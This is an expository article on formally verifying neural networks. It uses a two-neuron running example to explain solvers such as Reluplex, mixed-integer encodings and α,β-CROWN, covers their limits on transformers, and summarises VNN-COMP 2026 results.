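# Proving Statements About the Inside of Neural Networks, and Whether Stronger Solvers Are What It Needs

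## What it means to prove something about the inside of a network

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematical statements about trained neural networks. Most of this work concerns a network's outputs, such as proving that slightly brightening a photograph of a dog will not change the label "dog". Newer work uses the same tools to try to prove claims about the inside of the network, and about which inputs, neurons or groups of neurons are responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually support such claims by running the network on some inputs, observing what its parts do, and generalising. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes most existing work on patterns of neuron activity as learning statistical correlations, and asks whether anyone can trust or verify them.

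Model introspection here means that people or tools outside a network examine its internals to establish what it computes and why. It does not include a language model's statements about itself, which are self-reports.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a function that chains many simple functions together. Numbers enter at one end (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say) and pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, its weights, adds a constant, its bias, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, and afterwards they stay put. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write the work of layer i in two steps:

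ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, then z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here W holds the layer's weights, b holds its biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. In the networks that people have verified so far, σ is most often ReLU, the function max(0, z), which is either on, leaving a positive number unchanged, or off, turning a negative one into zero. Within any set of inputs for which every ReLU keeps the same status, the whole network is a linear function, so the graph of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges.

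The following network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and it will serve as the running example:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1]

The property to prove is that f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x in that interval. Two neurons allow four combinations of on and off, but only three cases remain because the first neuron can't be off while the second is on. That would require x to be below 0 and above 0.5 at once.

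- If x is between −1 and 0, both neurons are off and f(x) = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 0.5, only the first is on and f(x) = x, which climbs to 0.5.
- If x is between 0.5 and 1, both are on and f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which falls from 0.5 back to 0.

The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1. Those three lines cover infinitely many inputs, which running the network on one input at a time could not do.

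Testing can miss violations. Suppose the limit were 0.45 instead of 0.6, and someone tried eleven inputs spaced 0.2 apart from −1 to 1. The largest output among these is 0.4, so every test passes, but the property fails for every x between 0.45 and 0.55. A finer grid would catch this, and a fine grid is quick to test with only one input. But an image from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so trying only two brightness values per pixel would mean testing about 10²³⁶ images.

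A proof about "every input" covers only the inputs in a region that somebody chose. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distance between MNIST images of the same digit, defined as the largest difference at any single pixel. Even the closest pair was well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest perturbation in the 2021 edition of the field's annual competition. So a proof that covers every image within 0.05 of one training image doesn't cover any other image of that digit in the dataset.

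The gap between observing and proving also matters for findings about language models. An attention head is a component of a language model that determines how much each word in a text draws on each of the others. Wang and colleagues had labelled two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, as "duplicate-token heads", which link a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove, for each, that the word given most weight by the head would stay the same under every small perturbation of the numbers that encode the sentence. At a perturbation size of 0.0005, the proof succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on only one sentence for the other. The second head had behaved as its label predicts on only 36 of the 60 unperturbed sentences,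 so plain testing already hinted at a difference, and a failed proof does not show that the head's behaviour changes. Still, the two heads differ considerably in reliability despite sharing a label.

### The verification query

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the standard form of the problem. It has three ingredients: a network f, a condition ψ_in on the input, and a condition ψ_out that describes an *unsafe* output. The query is then:

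Is there an x such that ψ_in(x) and ψ_out(f(x)) both hold?

The property is proved if no such x exists. Any such x is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. ψ_out describes what should never happen. Kwiatkowska and Zhang start from the positive version, in which every input that satisfies a precondition must lead to an output that satisfies a postcondition, and then negate the postcondition to get something a program can search for. For the running example, ψ_in is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and ψ_out is f(x) > 0.6. The hand calculation shows that no x satisfies both. If 0.6 is replaced with 0.45, x = 0.5 satisfies both. Solvers report the first result as "unsatisfiable", which means the property is proved, and the second as "satisfiable".

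Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a slightly bigger network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and two outputs. The outputs are y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄, where z₃ and z₄ are the activations of the second hidden layer. They check whether y₁ ≥ y₂ whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. They write the network as a system of constraints and add the negated property, y₁ < y₂. An integer-programming solver finds that the system has no solution, which proves the property. A reader can prove it faster without a solver. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is at most 0, and the property holds for any inputs.

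A verifier is a program that answers such queries with a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A complete verifier may need a very long time. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

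Soundness is easy to lose without noticing. The GPT-2 results above concern the model's first layer, where Zhang and colleagues derive their bounds entirely by formula. For deeper layers, they approximate the network by a linear function and must allow for the approximation error. They have a formula that bounds this error, but in practice they use a tighter figure, estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The paper describes all its certified results as sound, and a search for counterexamples over 450 combinations of input and perturbation size found none. But by the definition just given, a bound that relies on samples is strong evidence but not proof.

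### Three claims about the inside, written as queries

Albarghouthi (2021) says that the properties in his textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concern a network's input–output behaviour and leave out how the network arrives at its answer. But the activation of an inner neuron is also a function of the input, so a query can include a condition on that neuron just as it can include one on the output. One can also change the network, for instance by removing parts of it, and ask about the input–output behaviour of the changed version. These two kinds of query cover a fair share of what researchers say about the insides of networks.

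**"These pixels decided the label."** Suppose a network labels an image 7, and someone claims that the pixels in the top bar of the digit decided the label. The input condition holds those pixels at their actual values and lets all the others vary within a stated range. The unsafe output is any label other than 7. If the query has no solution, the pixels form a sufficient explanation, which *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) defines as a set of features that, once fixed, guarantees the same prediction whatever the remaining features do. If the query has a solution, it is an image with the same top bar and a different label, and the next set tried in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) must fix additional features. The complete image is always a sufficient explanation but a useless one, so the goal is to find a small set. The procedure in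 *VeriX* (2022) frees one feature after another and calls a verifier each time. If the verifier is sound, the features that remain fixed guarantee the label. If it is incomplete, some of them may remain only because the verifier failed to prove that they could be freed.

**"This circuit produces the behaviour."** A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to produce the behaviour. In the running example, suppose the circuit is the first neuron alone. The second neuron is patched, meaning its activation is replaced with another value, here zero, which leaves ReLU(x). To compare the circuit with the network, Hadad and colleagues combine the two into one bigger network with a shared input. The query is whether any input produces an unsafe output, defined as a difference between the two larger than some tolerance, say 0.1. For x in [−1, 0.5] the two agree exactly, so the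 query has no solution and the circuit is faithful. For x in [−1, 1] the circuit is not faithful, because at x = 0.6 it gives 0.6 and the network gives 0.4. A researcher who tested only inputs up to 0.5 would have missed this difference.

**"This neuron pattern implies this output."** In the running example, one such claim is that whenever the second neuron is on, the output is below 0.5. To check it, the solver searches for an x in [−1, 1] with x − 0.5 > 0 and f(x) ≥ 0.5. None exists, because f(x) = 1 − x when x > 0.5. Such a pattern also makes the query easier to solve. If the pattern requires a neuron to be on, Geng and colleagues replace the constraint v = max(u, 0) with v = u and u ≥ 0, which leaves one case to consider instead of two.

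Before anyone can prove that a pattern holds in a real network, someone has to find the pattern. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that records activations on many inputs, fits a decision tree to them, and reads off rules of the form "if these neurons are in this state, the label is c". It then passes a rule to Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks. On a small MNIST network, Marobou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. With a rule for the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine wrong labels but ran out of time on the other three, taking 20 minutes in total. However, the rule for 5 sets thresholds on the network's last layer, one step from the label, while the rule for 2 lists the on/off status of fifteen neurons a layer earlier. The proof for 5 also covers less than the rule's wording suggests, because it applies only to images whose pixel values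 and activations fall within the ranges spanned by the 4,332 training images behind the rule.

Geng and colleagues got a stronger result for the digit 1. Their pattern includes each neuron that has the same status for at least 99% of the training images of a 1. They used Marabou to prove that any input that follows this pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any training image. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern, and the guarantee doesn't cover the other 176. A pattern with fewer neurons covers more images, but the proof is lost. When each digit's pattern included only neurons with the same status for *all* of its training images, 1,124 of the test images of a 1 followed the pattern for 1, but for any two digits it was possible to construct inputs that followed both patterns.

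Each of these translations narrows the everyday claim. "Decided the label" becomes "is enough to fix the label within this range", and "produces the behaviour" becomes "stays within 0.1 of the full network on this interval". Somebody has to choose the range, the tolerance and the value to patch in, and a different choice can make a true statement false, as it did for the one-neuron circuit. Some claims cannot be translated at all. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, and he is among those in the verification community who think specifying a property is harder than verifying it.

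People who want proofs like these for larger networks disagree about how to get them. Some would build stronger solvers. Others expect that understanding how a network works will shorten the proofs. A third group would train networks that are easier to check, and a fourth would accept guarantees weaker than proof. The groups disagree about whether computation is the real obstacle and whether the properties people care about can be written down.

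## How verifiers search for a proof and where the cost comes from

A ReLU network is linear for any one combination of on and off neurons, so a verifier can check a single combination by solving a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a linear function under linear inequalities. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A ReLU is *unstable* if its input can be either negative or positive within the region, and u unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵘ combinations. For 300 unstable neurons that is up to about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one, so a usable verifier has to settle many combinations at once.

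Albarghouthi separates constraint-based methods, which are complete, from abstraction-based methods, which use approximations and may not reach an answer. Reluplex and mixed-integer programming are constraint-based. Bound propagation is an approximation, but it becomes complete for ReLU networks when a verifier combines it with case splitting, as α,β-CROWN does.

The running example shows how each works. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), so f = p − 2q. The property to prove is still f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x between −1 and 1.

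### Reluplex: repair first, split later

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Writing each ReLU as "either on or off" and having the solver go through the combinations works only for very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs those outside their limits. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function. It repairs these inconsistencies in the same way as out-of-limit values, and splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs to that neuron.

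To disprove the false property f(x) ≤ 0.45 from the previous section, Reluplex searches for an x with an output of at least 0.46. It starts with x, p and q all at 0. The output is too small, so it raises p to 0.46. Now p no longer matches its input, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises x to 0.46. The second neuron's input is then −0.04, for which q = 0 is correct. All the constraints hold, so x = 0.46 is a counterexample, found without any splits.

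The property f(x) ≤ 0.6 is true, so the repairs can't succeed and Reluplex eventually splits, say on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, p is 0 and the output can't be positive. If it is on, p = x, and since q is never negative, an output above 0.6 requires x > 0.6. That puts x − 0.5 above 0.1, so the second neuron must be on, and Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. With both neurons on, the output is 1 − x, which exceeds 0.6 only if x < 0.4. This contradicts x > 0.6, so the property is proved.

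Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 neural networks replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice it can give. Six hidden layers between them contain 300 ReLUs in total. They compared Reluplex with other solvers on eight simple queries about two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The general SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second each and ran out of time on the other five, all of which required case splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

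Harder properties took far longer. One requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks with 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing, and timed out on the other four. Still, 1.5 million is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others, just as the second neuron in the example needed no split.

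### Writing a ReLU as a yes-or-no variable

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, left the search to a general optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l (below zero) and u (above zero). Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

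y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, so the neuron is off. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z, so the neuron is on. A stable neuron doesn't need the variable a.

The optimiser first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For the first neuron in the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so p ≤ a and p ≤ x + 1 − a. Adding these gives p ≤ (x + 1)/2. The maximum of p − 2q is then 0.75, at x = 0.5 with p = 0.75 and q = 0. The real network can't produce these values, because ReLU(0.5) is 0.5. They are possible here only because a is 0.75 rather than 0 or 1, so the optimiser branches on a. Setting a = 0 gives a maximum of 0 and setting a = 1 gives 0.5, both below 0.6.

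The verifier has to compute the limits l and u, and its speed depends heavily on how tight they are. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues' full method took 3.5 seconds per query on average. When they replaced l and u in the inequalities with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two absolute values, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of that time went into computing the limits, because a loose limit on one layer loosens the limits on every layer after it.

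### Bound propagation, and splitting when the bounds are too loose

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits layer by layer through the network, ending with a limit on the output. The simplest version uses intervals. If x is between −1 and 1, then p is between 0 and 1 and q is between 0 and 0.5. So f = p − 2q is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which isn't enough to prove that f stays below 0.6. The method loses accuracy because it does not account for p and q depending on the same x. It combines the largest p, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest q, which occurs only when x is 0.5 or less.

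Linear bounds keep track of x. CROWN, a bound propagation method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe and extend, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The slope α of the lower line is a free choice, since any value in that range gives a line that never rises above the ReLU. In the running example an upper limit on f needs an upper line for p and, because q enters with a minus sign, a lower line for q:

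f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it can reach 3, which is much worse. With α = 0.25 the x disappears and the bound is 0.75, the lowest any slope can give. In a network with thousands of neurons, a verifier can search for good slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step improvement also used to train networks. The search keeps the verifier sound, because even a badly chosen slope gives a true bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used such a search inside a complete verifier and reported speedups of up to five times over existing verifiers.

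A limit of 0.75 doesn't prove f ≤ 0.6, so the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. Splitting on the first neuron divides the interval at x = 0. For x below 0, both neurons are off and f = 0. For x between 0 and 1, p is exactly x, and f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5). Setting the slope α to 0.5 makes the right-hand side 0.5 for every x. f is therefore below 0.6 on both parts, and the proof is finished without splitting the second neuron.

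Looser bounds would have required more splits:

| Method | Upper limit on f before any split | Splits needed to prove f ≤ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, halving the range of x each time | 1 | 5 |
| Linear bounds, slope kept at 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 0.75 | 1 |

Interval arithmetic does so badly because its bounds can stay loose even when the verifier knows whether each neuron is on or off. Between 0.5 and 1 both neurons are on, but interval arithmetic still combines p = 1 with q = 0, so the verifier has to keep splitting the input range until the pieces are narrow enough.

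In the running example, a split only shortens the range of x. In a deeper network, a split on a hidden neuron gives an inequality that cuts across the input region at an angle, and CROWN alone can't use it. Suppose two inputs s and t each lie between −1 and 1, the current branch requires s − t ≥ 0, and another neuron receives 2t − s. Without the requirement, 2t − s can be as large as 3. Adding β(s − t), with β ≥ 0, never lowers the value on this branch, so an upper limit on the sum is also an upper limit on 2t − s. With β = 1 the sum is t, and the limit falls from 3 to 1. Wang and colleagues attach such a multiplier to every split and adjust the multipliers together with the slopes. The α,β-CROWN verifier is named after the slopes (α) and the multipliers (β).

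Earlier verifiers typically solved a linear program for each part of a split. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it can run on graphics processors, which handle many parts at the same time. Wang and colleagues report that their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

### How bad it can get

The number of unstable neurons predicts verification time better than the total number of neurons does, though not perfectly. Tjeng and colleagues compared MNIST networks under perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Two of them had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable neurons per query on average and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds, but one with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable,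 took 312 seconds. Time also depended on how many of the nine wrong labels the solver could rule out from the bounds alone, which was almost seven for the large network and none for the small one.

The search also rarely comes near its worst case. For the network with 121 unstable neurons, the worst case is 2¹²¹ branches, or about 10³⁶, but the optimiser explored fewer than two per query on average, and none for at least half of the queries. The limits l and u had already left very little to search.

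Nobody can promise that this will always happen, because the verification problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning another hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause. No known method solves all such problems quickly. To build the network, let each letter be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" is 1 − A. A clause then becomes

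1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether it can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that could always answer such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof has a gap because a network's inputs can be any real numbers. If every letter is 0.5, the terms in every clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula says. Katz and colleagues added neurons to rule out such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these neurons allow every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), the distance of x from 0.5, and requires it to be exactly 0.5, which leaves only 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that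 a correct "yes" is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed an input as the evidence, without showing that its numbers could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off status of each ReLU, since a linear program can then check whether a matching input exists.

Their argument implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Other simplifications don't help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and biases are limited to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. These results concern the worst case in each class, and the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic problems. Unless 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, no verifier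 can be fast on every network, but the results don't show how long a particular trained network will take to verify.

### Looking at several neurons together

A second obstacle limits how accurate the bounds can be. Before splitting, the mixed-integer program and the linear bounds both got stuck at 0.75 for the same reason. Given only that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, the tightest convex region around its graph is the triangle formed by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the line joining the graph's two ends. The point with x = 0.5, p = 0.75 and q = 0 lies inside the triangles for both neurons. So no method that relaxes the two neurons separately can get below 0.75 without tighter limits on their inputs, however much computing it uses. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

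The barrier disappears when the verifier considers the neurons together. Tjeng and colleagues point out that their four inequalities are as tight as possible only if nothing more is known about the ReLU's input. Usually more is known, since the input is a weighted sum of other values. In the running example, every x satisfies q ≥ p − 0.5. This inequality excludes the impossible point, where q is 0 and p − 0.5 is 0.25. Adding it lowers the limit on f to 0.5, which proves the property without any splits. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane. This one was easy to find, but a large network has a huge number of groups of neurons to consider, and each added inequality makes every bound slower to compute.

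α,β-CROWN has two extensions that use cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, measured their effect. On oval22, a benchmark with 30 queries, β-CROWN alone proved 20, and both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS proved 25. At most 29 of these queries could be provable. GCP-CROWN took about twice as long per proved query as β-CROWN did, while BICCOS took only slightly longer. On a benchmark of considerably larger networks, for images with 100 possible labels, BICCOS raised the number of proofs only from 119 to 121, with up to 168 possible.

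Zhou and colleagues add a technique they call clipping, which reuses information the verifier already has. In the running example, the linear bound with slope 0 is f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. This bound fails to prove the property for the whole interval, but it is at most 0.6 for every x up to 0.2, so that part needs no further work. On the remaining interval, from 0.2 to 1, the first neuron is always on, and a slope of 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.5, again without splitting.

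With many inputs, clipping leaves a box with a slanted piece cut off. *Relaxed* clipping replaces this shape with the smallest box that contains it, which is fast but restores some of the region that clipping removed. *Complete* clipping keeps the slanted cut and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, with a multiplier like β above. In the example with s and t, the limit as a function of β is |2 − β| + |β − 1|. The slope of this function changes only at β = 1 and β = 2, so checking those two points is enough to find the best value. One round of this calculation took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even though Zhou and colleagues stopped Gurobi after ten steps.

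On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The reduction was 79% for the ACAS Xu networks and 52% for nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems. But fewer subproblems don't always mean less time. On nn4sys, complete clipping required 2.1 million subproblems and 2,846 seconds, while the best version of relaxed clipping required 2.3 million subproblems but only 1,166 seconds. Some queries take a long time with or without clipping. Proving the stability of one controller for a simulated drone took the verifier about 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems with complete clipping. Without clipping, it hadn't finished after three days.

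NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, tries to avoid repeating failed work. It uses conflict-driven clause learning, a method from solvers for logic problems, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and records a rule against making them together again. In the running example, "first neuron off, second neuron on" is impossible, so the solver would record "the first is on or the second is off". This rule saves little with two neurons, but if the same two were part of a network with 300 unstable neurons, it would exclude a quarter of all the combinations. Reluplex already used conflicts to decide how many recent splits to undo, but a recorded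 rule also applies in branches that the solver hasn't reached yet.

### Why attention is harder than ReLU

One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, and all the methods so far benefit from this. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain functions that no number of splits can make exactly linear. GenBaB, another extension of α,β-CROWN, makes branch and bound work for general nonlinear functions. The natural place to split a ReLU is zero, but the verifier has to choose where to split a smooth curve. Splitting the curve gives two shorter stretches, each closer to a straight line than the whole. Some error always remains, so the verifier must keep splitting until the error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds, and it may never finish if that margin is zero.

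Attention computes its scores by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, a "query" and a "key". For two numbers that each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds over the whole range allow the product to be anything from −1 to 1 when both numbers are 0, though the true product is 0. Halving the range of one number halves the error at the centre of each new range, to 0.5. By comparison, the upper line for a ReLU on the same range is off by 0.5 at zero, and a single split removes that error completely. Treating the two numbers as independent can loosen the bounds further. If the numbers are always equal, their product is a square and can't be negative, but bounds that ignore this still go down to −1.

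Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the formula Albarghouthi gives, each weight is the exponential of one score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so every output depends on every input. With two scores between −1 and 1, the true weights lie between about 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 0.07 to 3.7, even though no weight can exceed 1. Better bounds use the fact that the same exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but they still have to enclose a curved surface in many dimensions.

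Layer normalisation, which transformers use to keep activations at a similar scale, subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. In practice it also adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. When the values are close together, the division can turn small changes in them into large changes in the output. Without the constant, for example, the pair 0.005 and −0.005 becomes 1 and −1, and swapping the two values, a change of only 0.01 in each, turns the result into −1 and 1. If the verifier's lower limit for the standard deviation is close to zero, its limits for the output become extremely wide, and they carry through to every later layer.

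Zhou and colleagues also tested a set of queries about vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on attention. β-CROWN proved 59% of the queries. Adding clipping reduced the average time per proof from 22 seconds to 11, but raised the share of proved queries only to 61%.

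## What verifiers can prove today and how far their answers can be trusted

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the best guide to what verifiers can do, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on the same queries. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the seventh edition, and the organisers presented the results on 24 July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 94% of the 3,373 main-track queries, with a proof or a counterexample.

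Every query has a time limit, such as 20 seconds for the smallest text classifiers and 116 seconds for the ACAS Xu networks. The limits within one benchmark, meaning a set of related queries, normally add up to at most six hours. Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools ran on a machine with a single 24 GB graphics card, and three on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. With 24 benchmarks in the main track, the highest possible score was 2,400.

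| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In both years the best tools combined bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound. The newcomer in second place works this way too, but people wrote little of its code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, build Vibecheck over two months, mostly with the language model Opus 4.8.

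SuperSimple, a verifier that does no splitting, shows how much proofs depend on it. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built it as a deliberately minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with CROWN's bounds, and returns no answer if they are too loose. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap comes from the choice of queries, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks and removed from several of them the queries that CROWN could prove without splitting.

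### A big network can be easier than a small one

Verifiers have become much faster on the networks they started with. In 2017, Reluplex spent about four and a half days on one ACAS Xu property and left four of the 45 networks unproved. In 2026, PyRAT took less than three seconds per network on the same property, though on much newer hardware. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries.

The table below lists the size of several networks alongside the question the verifier had to answer. The last column gives the results for α,β-CROWN.

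| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | Does a stability condition hold throughout a ring-shaped region? | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Does every point in a box around some paraphrases get the same label? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Does the advice obey a safety rule over a range of flight situations? | 186 of 186 |
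| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Does the label survive any change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value? | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Does the label survive small changes to every pixel value? | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Does the generated image show a vehicle at the requested distance? | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | Does the label survive the change? | 18 of 18 |

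α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. It had 20 minutes per query on average, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers, but the question also matters. Changing one pixel slightly leaves most neurons on the same side of zero, so the verifier has few cases to split. The benchmark's description gives the number of values that may change, from one pixel to the whole image, but not how far each may move, so "138 million parameters verified" does not by itself indicate a strong guarantee. The drone controller is the opposite case. It has only 275 parameters, but the property covers a large region, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties.

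Difficulty also depends on how someone writes the network down. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built the Relusplitter benchmark by rewriting existing networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs z. The expression

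2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. The network's behaviour hasn't changed, and neither has the property, but the verifier has more cases to consider. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 Relusplitter queries, while PyRAT settled 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

Verifiers can time out so often on image classifiers of moderate size that their results don't show which of two networks is more robust. Kaulen trained six networks to be robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. On images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with changes of up to 2/255, the verifier certified 66.0% of the images for one network and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.3% and timed out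 on 14.3%. The share of images on which each network is robust therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so either could be more robust.

### What the results on transformers and text cover

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation subtracts and divides by fixed numbers, so it is linear and avoids the division by near-zero values that makes layer normalisation hard to bound. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5% of the queries, about the same share that Zhou and colleagues had reported with clipping. Some of the image generators in the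 cGAN benchmark also contain vision transformers, but only five inputs vary in that benchmark.

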